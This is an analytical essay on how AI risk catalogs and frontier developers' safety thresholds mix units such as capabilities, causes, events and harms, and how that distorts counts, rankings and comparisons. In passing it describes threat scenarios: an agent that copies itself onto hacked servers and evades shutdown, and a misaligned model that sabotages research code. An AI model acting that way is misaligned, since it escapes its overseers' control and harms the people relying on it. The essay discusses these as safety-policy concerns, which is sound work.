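*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence on general-purpose AI for policymakers. More than 30 countries and international organizations nominated experts to advise on it. It covers "emerging risks", which arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. The 2025 edition also covered bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright, all of which are on NIST's list.

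They put capabilities in the first chapter, risks in the second and risk management in the third. This already separates capabilities from the rest. The chapter on risks has three parts, which Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* summarizes:

- *Malicious use*: somebody intentionally uses AI to cause harm.
- *Malfunctions*: AI systems fail or operate outside their intended limits.
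- *Systemic risks*: AI causes broader harm to society.

The first two parts describe how a risk arises, while the third seems to describe how widely the harm spreads. But the third can also be read as describing how a risk arises, because AI could displace workers without being misused or malfunctioning.

The eight entries below the top level are all in plausible places, but they have different units. Under malicious use, "cyberattacks" are things people do, while "biological and chemical risks" is named after the dangerous materials. Under malfunctions, "reliability challenges" concerns a property of AI systems, and "loss of control" is an event. Both entries under systemic risks, "labour market impacts" and "risks to human autonomy", are about what people might lose.

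An entry can arise in a way its heading doesn't imply. A chatbot could manipulate people without a malicious user, and somebody could deliberately release an AI system that nobody can control. The voice fraud is easy to place under "AI-generated content and criminal activity", where Bengio and colleagues discuss scams and fraud.

Mixed units cause few problems in a document like this, because a section on cyberattacks can discuss the AI system's abilities, the attackers and the victims in turn, whatever its heading. The mixing would matter more if someone copied the eight headings into a checklist.

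The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), an earlier edition, also separated "risks" from "cross-cutting risk factors", which are conditions that contribute to several risks. Opacity would fit well among these factors. The 2026 edition's table of contents has no heading for cross-cutting risk factors.

### The AIAAIC critique

Others have complained about this kind of mixing. Charlie Pownall founded AIAAIC, which keeps a public database of more than 1,500 incidents and issues involving AI and algorithms. Pownall and Kanayama (2025), in *Risks vs. Harms*, an opinion piece, argue that industry and academia regularly confuse the two terms in the title. They give three main examples:

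- A Microsoft taxonomy lists "inadequate fail-safes" as a harm.
- A 2023 paper by Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell lists security breaches as a harm, next to monetary loss and damage to reputation.
- The 2025 International AI Safety Report cited AIAAIC's own taxonomy of harms as a taxonomy of hazards.

The first two are good examples of mixed units. An inadequate fail-safe is a weak barrier, which makes it a risk source, and a security breach is an event that may or may not hurt anyone. Microsoft's page is titled "Types of harm", so a missing safeguard looks out of place there. The third is a citation error, and the title of the AIAAIC paper supports the complaint. *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues, 2024) sets out to classify harms "as distinguished from causes or risks". Pownall co-wrote the paper.

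The definitions in the critique are weaker than the examples. Pownall and Kanayama define risks as negative impacts that "will occur" and harms as damage or loss that has already occurred. The standard definitions make risk depend on probability, but "will occur" treats the impact as certain. Pownall and Kanayama may have meant "may occur", but even then risk and harm would differ only in timing, which doesn't explain what is wrong with their own examples. A fail-safe can be inadequate for years without becoming a harm, because an inadequate fail-safe is a different kind of thing from a harm.

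The AIAAIC taxonomy also departs from the definition. Abercrombie and colleagues let people who classify an incident mark each harm as "actual" or "potential". A potential harm is one that is reasonably likely to occur, so it need not have happened yet.

Abercrombie and colleagues' taxonomy divides nine types of harm, including physical, psychological, financial and environmental harm, into 69 specific harms. The nine types are fairly uniform, since each describes a kind of damage, but the specific harms are less so. "Confidentiality loss", the unauthorized sharing of sensitive information, is very close to the security breach that Pownall and Kanayama object to. "Electoral interference", generating false information that can mislead voters, is an act. Abercrombie and colleagues also include Critch and Russell's paper in a table of harm taxonomies, though that paper's title calls it a taxonomy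 of risks.

The voice fraud would match two of the specific harms: "impersonation/identity theft", which is what the criminal does, and "financial/earnings loss", which is what the company suffers. The taxonomy allows several harms per incident, so both can be recorded. But even a catalog meant to list only harms includes two steps of the same pathway.

Pownall and Kanayama also say that the confusion may lead to misguided legislation and to companies neglecting present harms, but they do not name a law that went wrong for this reason. They note that the EU AI Act and NIST's framework define and apply risk differently, but different definitions are not evidence of bad law. A law can also avoid the problem by describing the conduct it restricts. For example, the EU AI Act, as the AIR team quotes it, addresses AI systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age or disability. That wording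 would work whether or not its drafters had confused risks with harms.

In much of the piece, Pownall and Kanayama argue that policymakers should pay more attention to present problems, such as biased hiring software, than to speculative ones, such as superintelligence. They may be right, but someone who used "risk" and "harm" correctly could still disagree with those priorities.

### Fifty-two entries, sorted by unit

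The distinction between risk and harm is also too coarse to describe what these catalogs contain. The table sorts entries from all four by unit. It includes all twelve of NIST's risks, the 16 second-level categories of AIR 2024, and the eight entries in the Safety Report. For the Atlas, it uses the first entry in each of the 16 groups on IBM's *AI risk atlas* web page from February 2025, which predates the agentic category. Each entry is sorted by its definition, or by its name if the catalog doesn't define it. Deliberate uses of AI and attacks on AI systems count as causes.

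| Unit | NIST | IBM | AIR 2024 | Safety Report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | CBRN information or capabilities; dangerous, violent or hateful content; information integrity; information security; intellectual property; obscene, degrading or abusive content | – | – | – |
| Propensity | Confabulation; harmful bias or homogenization | Incomplete advice; hallucination | – | – |
| Property | – | Poor model accuracy; inaccessible training data; lack of system transparency | – | Reliability challenges |
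| Hazard | – | – | Violence and extremism; hate and toxicity; sexual content | Biological and chemical risks |
| Other risk source | Human-AI configuration; value chain and component integration | Data usage restrictions; personal information in data; data bias; data usage rights restrictions; model usage rights restrictions | – | – |
| Cause | – | Data poisoning; prompt injection attack; membership inference attack; non-disclosure | Security risks; operational misuses; political usage; deception; manipulation; defamation; discrimination and bias; privacy; criminal activities | AI-generated content and criminal activity; influence and manipulation; cyberattacks |
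| Event | – | Exposing personal information | – | Loss of control |
| Harm | Data privacy; environmental impacts | Impact on cultural diversity | Child harm; self-harm; economic harm; fundamental rights | Labour market impacts; risks to human autonomy |

Every catalog in the table mixes at least three kinds of unit, and IBM's mixes six. Causes are the most common, at 16 of the 52 entries, though nine of those come from AIR 2024. No other kind makes up more than a fifth of the 52. Only nine entries are harms, so these catalogs mostly list things that come before the harm.

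Some of these entries could reasonably be classified differently. All six capabilities come from NIST, and they count as capabilities only if "eased production" is treated as something an AI system can do. Someone classifying by label would call two of them content, and therefore hazards. The four harms in AIR 2024 are classified as harms mainly because of their names, and the entries beneath them are mostly uses and content. Reclassifying those four would leave AIR 2024 with only two units, causes and hazards, while the other three catalogs would still have at least four each.

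## What goes wrong when the entries are counted or ranked?

A mixed list is adequate for looking up a risk, but counting or ranking requires entries that are separate and comparable. If two entries name different stages of one pathway, adding them counts the pathway twice, and ranking them compares a cause with its own effect.

### One loss entered four times

Suppose a company keeps a risk register with an estimated loss next to each risk. It thinks the voice fraud has a 10% chance of costing it $10 million this year, an expected loss of $1 million. Four managers, each responsible for one entry, ask what losses could come from their entry, and all four think of the voice fraud.

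| Entry | Unit | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Voice imitation | Capability | $1 million |
| Misuse | Cause | $1 million |
| Fraud | Harm | $1 million |
| Opacity | Property | $1 million |
| Total | | $4 million |

Each line is defensible by itself. If the AI system could not imitate voices, or the criminal did not want to steal, this fraud would not happen, so removing either would save the whole $1 million. The figure for opacity assumes that engineers would have repaired the faulty filter if they could have found the fault. A company deciding what to spend money on needs estimates like these, but it can't add them up, because they count the same loss more than once.

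The inflated total can also change priorities. If a warehouse fire has an expected loss of $2 million and only one line in the register, it should rank above the voice fraud, but the fraud's inflated total of $4 million puts the fire second.

This register is invented. None of the studies below makes the mistake so plainly, but several have overlapping entries that make such a mistake easy.

### Why "likelihood" favors capabilities

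Suppose a capability will exist with probability 0.9, somebody will then misuse it with probability 0.2, and the misuse will lead to harm with probability 0.1:

$$P(\text{harm}) = 0.9 \times 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.018$$

The capability has a likelihood of 90%, the misuse 18% and the harm 1.8%, so ranking by likelihood puts the capability first and the harm last. Almost any numbers would rank the entries within one pathway in the order of its steps, because each further step can only lower the probability or leave it the same.

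The error matters more when a list covers several pathways. Suppose a second capability has a 0.3 probability of existing, a 0.5 probability of being misused if it exists, and a 0.4 probability of causing harm if it is misused. The chance of harm is 6%, more than three times that of the first pathway, yet the likelihood ranking puts the second capability well below the first.

### What an expert survey asked

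The largest survey to rank the MIT subdomains avoids this error. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-round Delphi study with 272 experts. In a Delphi study, experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. According to MIT FutureTech, the experts judged how likely each level of harm was "to occur from" the named risk over five years. They split 100 points among five levels, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

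The task was to estimate how much harm would come from a dangerous capability, not whether the capability would exist. The "likelihood" axis on MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* chart likewise shows the combined probability of substantial, severe or catastrophic harm.

The distinction is easy to lose in a summary. Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, describe the experts as judging the probability that the risks "would materialize". For a capability, that probability would be the 0.9 in the example above, not the 0.018. The mistake did not affect their analysis, because they used only the survey's ratings of how vulnerable each industry is.

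The five entries with the highest average severity have at least four different units:

| Entry | Unit | Severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophic harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | Capability | 3.49 | 21.5% |
| Competitive dynamics | Cause | 3.49 | 16.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | Cause | 3.49 | 21.0% |
| Power centralization | Harm | 3.47 | 18.0% |
| False or misleading information | Propensity | 3.44 | 12.8% |

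Asking about harm makes these entries comparable, but they still overlap. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that an AI system that helps somebody make a bioweapon plausibly belongs under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. An expert could therefore have the same attack in mind for both estimates, and for the competitive dynamics estimate too if a rushed release had made the system available.

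This makes it hard to say how likely any catastrophe is. The experts gave 18 of the 24 entries at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm. Those chances add up to at least 180%, which is impossible for a probability. If the 18 were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be at least 85%, since $1 - 0.9^{18} \approx 0.85$. If they mostly described the same few catastrophes, it could be close to the 21.5% for dangerous capabilities alone. Saeri and colleagues warn that they did not assess this joint probability and that the outcomes are probably correlated.

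The same problem applies to the benefits of safeguards. In a second scenario, where governments and companies take cost-effective precautions, the chance of catastrophe fell by about ten percentage points for dangerous capabilities and nine for weapons and cyberattacks. Some of the same improvement may be counted in both figures.

An entry that comes early in many pathways might also score high simply because its score includes the harm from all of them. That could partly explain why dangerous capabilities and competitive dynamics ranked at the top, but the survey can't show whether it does. The differences in severity are tiny, and experts rated only the subjects they knew, so the number of raters per entry ranged from 34 to 163.

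Overlap distorts votes differently. Saeri and colleagues also asked every expert to pick their top three concerns. Of these experts, 26.8% picked weapons and cyberattacks, and 21.6% picked dangerous capabilities. Someone worried about AI-designed bioweapons could have picked either entry or both, so the share of experts who picked at least one could be from 26.8% to 48.4%.

### Coverage scores

Slattery and colleagues give each document in the MIT repository a coverage score, which is the share of the repository's 24 subdomains that the document addresses. *Model Evaluation for Extreme Risks*, by Shevlane and colleagues, scores 8% because it covers two subdomains, one for dangerous capabilities and one for cyberattacks and weapons. The repository draws on the paper for nine kinds of capability, including deception, political strategy and self-proliferation, but all nine fall in the dangerous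 capabilities subdomain, so they count only once toward the score.

If each of the nine had its own line, the list would have 32 lines and the paper would cover ten of them, or 31%. The score therefore depends heavily on where the taxonomy makes fine distinctions. This recount doesn't show how many of the 22 missing subdomains the paper addresses under another unit.

One way to estimate that is to credit each capability to the misuse or behavior it makes possible. Persuasion would count toward large-scale influence and toward fraud and manipulation, while deception and self-proliferation would count toward AI systems that pursue their own goals. The paper would then cover five subdomains, or 21%. By this estimate, the difference in units explains three of the 22 gaps. The other 19, such as environmental harm and unfair discrimination, are outside the scope of a paper on extreme risks. Another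 reader might classify one or two subdomains differently, but scope would still explain most of the low score.

Other documents also suggest that scope matters more. The catalog of risk sources by Gipiškis and colleagues covers the most subdomains, 20 of 24, even though it lists things far from the final harm. A report on multi-agent risks by Hammond and colleagues covers only one because it has one subject.

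The scores also depend on whether coverage is counted by subdomain or by domain. Shevlane and colleagues' paper covers 8% of the subdomains but 29% of the seven broader domains. Coders also put each entry in only one subdomain, so a short list can't score high. The twelve risks in NIST's profile could cover at most twelve subdomains if each were coded once, and they cover ten.

Slattery and colleagues conclude from an average of eight subdomains per document that most existing taxonomies are partial. This is fair, but the number of subdomains is a poor way to judge any one document.

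### Model cards, research and incidents

Coverage comparisons become harder when the sources are different kinds of document. Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, compared three sources using the seven MIT domains. The first was model cards, the descriptions that developers publish with their models, from the sharing platform Hugging Face. The second was an earlier version of the MIT repository, with 967 entries. The third was the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI systems caused harm or failed. The shares differ widely:

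| Domain | Model cards | MIT repository | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious actors and misuse | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Human-computer interaction | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

Rao and colleagues conclude that developers and researchers both have blind spots about malicious use and misinformation.

Part of the gap for developers probably comes from mixed units. One model card's description, "outputs realistic faces", names a capability, while the matching incident would be a scam that used such a face. Rao and colleagues rightly call the description too vague to help prevent harm, but its author did notice the first step of the pathway to harm. Many other mentions describe properties that involve no criminal or victim, such as trouble with texts longer than 128 tokens (the word fragments that language models process).

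Scope matters at least as much. A model card describes one model, so it is an odd place to discuss job losses. The incident database records events, so it misses slow changes. Rao and colleagues make this point when they defend researchers' attention to social and economic harm.

Shares of a total are also poor evidence of what people overlook. If every developer listed nine technical faults and one risk of fraud, fraud would make up 10% of the mentions even though nobody had forgotten it. Copying distorts the shares further. The comparison uses 37,401 mentions from model cards. Elsewhere in the study, Rao and colleagues reduced these mentions to 2,863 distinct risks, so each risk appears about 13 times on average. The incident database groups its 4,406 news reports into 869 incidents.

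Much of the smaller gap, between researchers' 17% and the incidents' 22%, may come from who did the coding. People sorted the repository's entries, while a language model sorted the incidents. When Rao and colleagues had the model sort the repository too, it agreed with the human coders 83% of the time. It put 32 entries under malicious use that the human coders had put elsewhere, and Rao and colleagues found many such disagreements reasonable because the categories overlap. Those 32 entries are about 3% of the repository, so using the same coder for both sources could narrow the gap by up to three of its five percentage points.

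Overlapping categories have been shown to cause that disagreement. Nobody has measured how much mixed units contribute to the much larger gap between model cards and incidents. Model cards mention malicious use less often, but this doesn't show that the people who write them fail to foresee it.

### A thousand governance documents

Governance documents pose a further problem because they mostly describe remedies. *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), announced a project that compared more than 1,000 laws, standards and other documents with the MIT subdomains. A language model rated how fully each document covered each subdomain. A document can score on several subdomains, so an AI law about hacking can count toward both cyberattacks and dangerous capabilities.

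The MIT AI Risk Initiative lists security vulnerabilities, governance failure, lack of robustness, privacy and lack of transparency as the subdomains covered by the most documents. Environmental harm, power centralization and the devaluation of human work are among those covered by the fewest.

Governance failure is a strange entry to count here because almost any law about AI is an attempt to prevent it. A careless coder could therefore mark it as covered in nearly every document. To avoid this, the project counts a description of governance structures only if the document explains how they might fail. Still, the MIT AI Risk Initiative found that the language model tends to overestimate coverage when a document contains language about governance. The effect of this error on the ranking is unknown.

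The difference in units may also help explain the rest of the ranking. A law can require a developer to secure or document a system, so it is natural for laws to mention robustness and transparency. Power centralization is an outcome, and a law might address it by regulating mergers without naming it as an AI risk. This explanation is plausible, but the mapping doesn't test it.

Scope affects the results because the collection consists mostly of US federal documents and normally leaves out general laws that also apply to AI. The voice fraud, for example, is a crime under ordinary fraud law, which need not mention AI. Hung and colleagues, who studied 684 of the federal documents, stress that low coverage does not mean inadequate regulation.

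They also built a score for how far the attention each industry gets differs from its vulnerability. For industry $j$:

$$D_j = \sqrt{\frac{1}{24}\sum_{i=1}^{24}(v_{ij} - s_{ij})^2}$$

Here $v_{ij}$ is the experts' rating of the industry's vulnerability to risk $i$, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and $s_{ij}$ is the share of documents mentioning that risk that also mention the industry. All 24 subdomains have equal weight. A cyberattack on a bank can therefore affect the score for finance through three subdomains (security vulnerabilities, cyberattacks and dangerous capabilities), while environmental harm enters through only one. Hung and colleagues checked how the results changed when they left out the AI welfare subdomain, but they did not test merging overlapping subdomains. Double counting is possible, but nobody has shown that it changes the order of the industries.

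### Counting failures and harms separately

*A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) counts harms separately from their causes. The researchers coded each of 499 publicly reported incidents twice, once using a list of 41 harms, such as financial loss, and once using a list of 14 "failure modes", the technical or human problems behind the harm, such as malicious use or hallucination. Two researchers did the coding and discussed every disagreement.

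Each incident could have up to two harms and any number of failure modes. The counts for the 12 categories of harm add up to 802, which is 61% more than the number of incidents, and those for the 14 failure modes add up to 557. Anyone who treated either total as the number of incidents would count some incidents more than once. Li and colleagues say that the totals exceed the number of incidents.

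This data includes the voice fraud, in which several companies lost money to criminals who used AI to impersonate their executives. Each case has one failure mode, malicious use, but can have two harms, impersonation and financial loss. Other cases have more than one failure mode. When lawyers presented invented court cases, Li and colleagues recorded both hallucination by the AI system and improper use by the person who failed to check its output, and both were necessary for the harm.

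One count therefore can't be converted into the other. Malicious use appears 198 times, and harms to people's autonomy, a category that includes impersonation, appear 178 times. Those totals alone are consistent with anywhere from 0 to 178 incidents involving both. Only the paired coding shows that malicious use was the failure most often linked to autonomy harms. Malicious use was also the failure most often linked to political, psychological and financial harms, so it is hard to infer from a count of malicious uses which kind of harm followed.

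Li and colleagues note that even with paired coding, the links are correlations. News reports favor sensational cases such as deepfakes. When a report did not establish whether harm had occurred, the coders assumed the worst case, as they did for a case in which a chatbot persuaded a user to have a pet dog put down. For incidents with more than two harms, they recorded only the two most severe, so the harm totals leave some harms out.

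The two lists are not perfectly uniform either. Hallucination is a propensity while malicious use is a cause, and "impersonation" describes an act as much as a loss. But putting harms in their own column prevents the worst confusion, in which a failure and the harm it leads to look like two separate incidents.

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's incident tracker also sorts each case by the Causal and Domain Taxonomies, then uses a language model to rate the damage separately. The *Harm Taxonomy* describes 13 types of harm, including physical, financial and psychological harm, each with five levels from negligible to catastrophic. The voice fraud would stay under fraud in the Domain Taxonomy, and its financial damage would get its own rating.

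Counts based on this scale still need care because one incident can cause several types of harm, so the totals overlap, and "negligible" includes incidents with no reported harm of that type. The scale also rates one incident at a time, so it misses harms that build up across many events, such as worker displacement.

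## What happens when two developers' threat models are compared through a mixed list?

People often compare AI developers by taking a list of risks and ticking the ones each company covers. If the list mixes units, two companies can get a tick in the same row for different commitments, and a company can get a blank in one row for a danger it handles under another.

### Three developers and one pathway

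Suppose a criminal rents an AI agent and tells it to copy itself onto hacked servers and run scams from them. The police arrest the criminal, but the copies carry on, and nobody can find them all. Three invented developers want to prevent this, and each watches a different part of the pathway:

- Developer A tracks a capability. It tests whether its model can copy itself to another computer, and adds safeguards if the model succeeds in at least half of the trials.
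- Developer B tracks an outcome, loss of control, which it describes as "autonomous replication that we cannot stop". It adds safeguards if the estimated chance reaches one in 10,000 a year.
- Developer C tracks misuse by outsiders. It pays testers to make harmful requests, including requests that the agent copy itself, and adds safeguards if more than one in 1,000 gets through.

A researcher compares the three by searching their published documents for the entries on a mixed list:

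| Entry | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous replication | Yes | Yes | – |
| Loss of control | – | Yes | – |
| Misuse | – | – | Yes |

The first row contains a *false match*. A and B appear to cover the same risk because they use the same label, but they track different units. A tests an ability in a laboratory, while B estimates how often an event will happen in the world. B may never have tested whether its model can replicate, and A may have no plan for finding runaway copies.

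C's blank for loss of control is a *false gap*, a risk that a developer seems to omit but covers under another unit. In this pathway, people lose control of the agent only because a customer told it to copy itself, and C tries to block that request. But if a model copied itself without being told to, safeguards against customers would not help, and the gap would be real.

The researcher might also want to know whether A or B has the stricter threshold. That depends on facts that neither threshold contains:

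$$P(\text{loss of control}) = P(\text{attempt}) \times P(\text{copy} \mid \text{attempt}) \times P(\text{no shutdown} \mid \text{copy})$$

A's threshold concerns only the middle term, while B's concerns the whole product. With made-up numbers, two models can come out in opposite orders:

| | Skilled model, few customers | Weaker model, open to all |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody attempts it this year | 1% | 20% |
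| The model succeeds in copying itself | 50% | 10% |
| Nobody can shut the copies down | 1% | 1% |
| Chance of loss of control | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
| Crosses A's threshold | Yes | No |
| Crosses B's threshold | No | Yes |

Neither threshold is stricter than the other. To convert one into the other, the researcher would need to know how many people will try and how well the shutdown works, which a list of risks doesn't include.

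### The three shared domains

Real developers publish their thresholds in safety frameworks, documents that set out which severe dangers a company watches for and what it will do if a model becomes dangerous enough. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers with such a document. (METR is a research organization that evaluates AI models.)

In its 2025 report on taxonomies and thresholds, the Frontier Model Forum describes an emerging consensus on three domains:

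- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats
- advanced cyber threats
- advanced autonomous behavior threats

Every member's framework covers at least two of the domains. This is agreement about subject matter, but the third domain, "autonomous behavior", is broad. It includes acting against human intentions, which is a propensity, and automating AI research, which is a capability. Two companies could both count as covering it without sharing any tests.

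The Forum also separates two types of threshold that developers use in sequence. An *enabling capability threshold* marks an ability that could make extreme harm possible if the company released the model without further safeguards. Meta's example is "PhD level proficiency in biology", which might help someone develop a biological weapon. Once a model crosses that threshold, the company uses an *acceptable training or deployment threshold* to decide whether its safeguards make the model safe enough to release or train further.

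A fair comparison therefore has to compare thresholds from the same stage of review. A company that reports a model over its capability threshold has started the kind of review that a model over a deployment threshold has already failed.

The Forum also calls the deployment type "outcome-focused thresholds". Several of them measure safeguards, although the name suggests that they measure harm. Amazon, for example, asks whether its safeguards stop malicious people from reliably getting the dangerous capability out of the model, which is a question about a barrier, as the earlier sections use the term.

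### What the cyber thresholds measure

Four large developers all plan for AI-assisted cyberattacks, but their thresholds measure different things.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) measures ability in three "areas of frontier capability": biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches the "Critical" level in cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help.

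Google DeepMind measures *uplift*, which is how much more an attacker can do with the AI system than without it. *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), a comparison by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, describes the company's cyber and CBRN thresholds as qualitative thresholds for uplift. Uplift depends on the attacker's skill as well as the model. An expert hacker may gain little from a system that would greatly help a beginner.

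Meta starts from outcomes. According to the Frontier Model Forum, Meta's 2025 framework rates a model "Moderate", "High" or "Critical" by its potential to enable catastrophic scenarios in the planned type of release. A model might get one rating if Meta keeps it on its own servers and another if anyone can download it. The outcomes also mix units, since an automated break-in to a well-protected corporate network is an event, while widespread economic damage from scams is a harm. Someone who looked for a "fraud" heading in the framework would wrongly conclude that Meta had ignored fraud.

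Anthropic's main policy, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), has no cyber threshold. The version that took effect in July lists four thresholds: two for chemical and biological weapons, one for misaligned AI systems and one for automated research. But the company's Frontier Compliance Framework, published in December 2025 to comply with a California law, does cover cyber offense. A policy proposal by Anthropic (2026) also lists offensive cyber operations as one of four categories of catastrophic risk.

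| Developer | Cyber threshold | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | What the model can do | Capability |
| Google DeepMind | How much the model helps an attacker | Capability, relative to a person and a baseline |
| Meta | Whether the release would enable a named scenario | Event or harm |
| Anthropic | None in the main policy; covered in a separate document | – |

Anthropic's blank differs slightly from the false gap in the invented example, because the missing risk is in another document rather than under another unit. Comparing documents that have the same purpose avoids this problem. OpenAI also has two documents. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework for legal compliance and described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation for its approach. Somebody who compared OpenAI's legal document with Anthropic's voluntary one could wrongly conclude that the companies are concerned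 about different risks, when the difference comes from the documents' purposes.

Suppose the companies agree on the facts about one model, which finds software flaws as well as the best human hackers do. It might cross an ability threshold on that evidence alone. If attackers can already download a free model that is nearly as good, the uplift is small. If the developer plans to let only a few security firms use it, the release may not make any catastrophic scenario possible. Three companies could therefore rate the model differently while disagreeing only about what to measure.

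Company announcements need to be read with the same care. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, OpenAI (2026) announced in August that, based on internal tests and expert assessments, it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. This was a serious finding about what the model might be able to do, but it did not estimate how likely a major attack had become.

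The standard of proof also matters, because "cannot rule out" is easier to satisfy than "has demonstrated". A competitor with an identical threshold and model could announce nothing if it waited for a demonstration.

### Different baselines for the same unit

Two thresholds that both measure uplift may still be incomparable, because uplift needs a starting point and developers choose different ones. The Frontier Model Forum reports these as of 2025:

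- Anthropic used a fixed 2023 baseline for its initial assessments, before it took safeguards into account.
- Microsoft compared a model with currently available tools, including models that anyone can download.
- Amazon compared it with publicly available research and existing tools.
- Meta looked for "net new" outcomes, which nobody could already achieve with existing resources, including other companies' frontier models.

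Suppose 2% of unskilled attackers could break into a hospital's network with the tools of 2023, 9% can with today's tools, and 10% could with a new model. The new model adds eight percentage points compared with 2023 and one compared with today. One company could treat the model as a large increase in danger while another treated it as a negligible one, and both would call their figure "uplift".

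A moving baseline can also miss a gradual rise in risk. If ten models in a row each add one point to the attackers' success rate, the rate rises by ten points even though no model adds much to what was already available. The Forum calls this "risk creep". A fixed baseline avoids the problem, but the Forum notes that it could hold back a careful developer while competitors proceed with weaker safeguards.

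Anthropic still uses the best AI models of 2023 as the baseline for one of its thresholds, which covers novel chemical and biological weapons. It asks whether a well-funded team could use the model being assessed in place of a rare expert whom the team would need to recruit if it had only those 2023 models.

### What the AI research thresholds measure

Thresholds for AI that does AI research show the same variety, sometimes within a single company.

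Anthropic will consider its threshold crossed if its models have the capability to replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at competitive cost. It will also consider the threshold crossed if the pace of AI progress doubles, probably because of automated research, and looks likely to accelerate further. This second condition is a change in the world, so it is closer to an event than to a capability.

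Anthropic explains the doubling with an example. Suppose that in a normal year, developers use three times as much computing power and their methods become three times as efficient, so the combined gain is ninefold. Doubling the rate means fitting two such years into one:

$$(3 \times 3)^2 = 81$$

The gain would be 81-fold, not 18-fold. Anthropic also warns that doubling researchers' productivity does not necessarily double progress.

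After readers found the wording ambiguous, Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that its phrase about compressing two years of progress into one referred to overall AI capabilities, not researchers' productivity. In July, it decided that steady or slowing progress would not cross the threshold, even if progress would be far slower without AI tools, because the policy is meant to catch the start of rapid self-improvement. It conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

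Both of these possible false matches came from a single sentence in Anthropic's policy. A reader who compared its "doubling" with another company's estimate of researcher productivity would have been comparing an output with an input, and the original wording did not make that clear.

OpenAI's two levels for AI self-improvement also use different units. A model reaches "High" if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, which is uplift. It reaches "Critical" if it amounts to a superhuman research scientist, which is a capability, or if, for several months, it lets the company make a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. The Future of Life Institute says the "Critical" level has a more quantitative baseline than OpenAI's other indicators.

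Google DeepMind's 2025 framework also separates the ability to automate a research team's work from an acceleration in AI progress. Meta's 2025 framework has no threshold for AI research, since it covers only cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks.

Anthropic reacts when AI progress is twice as fast, and OpenAI reacts at "Critical" when it is five times as fast. Progress that is three times as fast could cross Anthropic's threshold but not OpenAI's "Critical" threshold. This does not make Anthropic's policy stricter overall, because OpenAI's "High" level might be crossed long before either speed, and the two companies measure progress differently and against different periods.

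The companies also attach different consequences to their thresholds. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI's "Critical" level leads to a halt in development. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, says that Anthropic's original policy similarly committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next capability level. In its July 2026 policy, Anthropic promises to delay only in particular circumstances, such as when it has a clear lead over its competitors and cannot make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. Anthropic argues that if one careful company paused, less careful ones could set the pace.

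### A false gap for misalignment

Anthropic has a threshold for "misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings", and OpenAI has no tracked category with a similar name. A table of headings would therefore show a largely false gap at OpenAI, which requires safeguards against misalignment when a model reaches the "High" level in cybersecurity. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 revision, notes that the new version prominently covers misalignment in models the company uses internally, and that cybersecurity is the only category that triggers the misalignment safeguards.

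Hacking capability is a reasonable trigger, because a misaligned model that is good at hacking could do far more damage than one that is not. But the commentary's point also shows what this trigger leaves out. A model with mediocre hacking skills could still sabotage a company's research if staff trusted it to write and check their code. OpenAI's cyber trigger would miss that model, while Anthropic's threshold is designed for it.

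Anthropic's threshold combines several units in one entry. It applies to AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets, which describes affordance and setting. The systems must also have a moderate capacity for independent action and deception, which is a capability. Finally, they must plausibly be able to carry out sabotage that greatly raises the odds of a later catastrophe, which is an event and its consequence. Anthropic heads the column "Capability or usage threshold", so the wider scope is deliberate.

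This combination is harder to compare with other developers' thresholds, but it describes the danger better than any one of its parts. A model that can deceive people but has no access to anything important cannot do much sabotage.

### Labels that change over time

A comparison between two versions of one company's framework can fail in the same way. Anthropic's original policy had a threshold for autonomous replication and adaptation. In October 2024, after deciding that the abilities it had originally described did not justify stronger safeguards, Anthropic replaced the threshold with a "checkpoint", which leads to more testing and faster preparation but does not automatically trigger those safeguards. A reader who ticked "autonomous replication" for both versions would miss the change.

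The same revision changed the unit of another label, "AI Safety Level" (ASL). The label had referred both to models and to the safeguards around them, but after the revision it referred only to safeguards. An older statement that a model "is ASL-2" and a newer one that it "has ASL-2 protections" therefore describe different things.

### What a reader can conclude from matching labels

If two frameworks both have a cyber threshold, a reader can conclude that both companies consider AI-assisted cyberattacks serious enough to plan for, and can use the shared label to find where to start reading. The label does not show that the same model would prompt both companies to act, or that they would take the same action. To determine that, the reader needs to know what each threshold measures, which attackers and baseline it assumes, what counts as proof, and what the company has promised to do.

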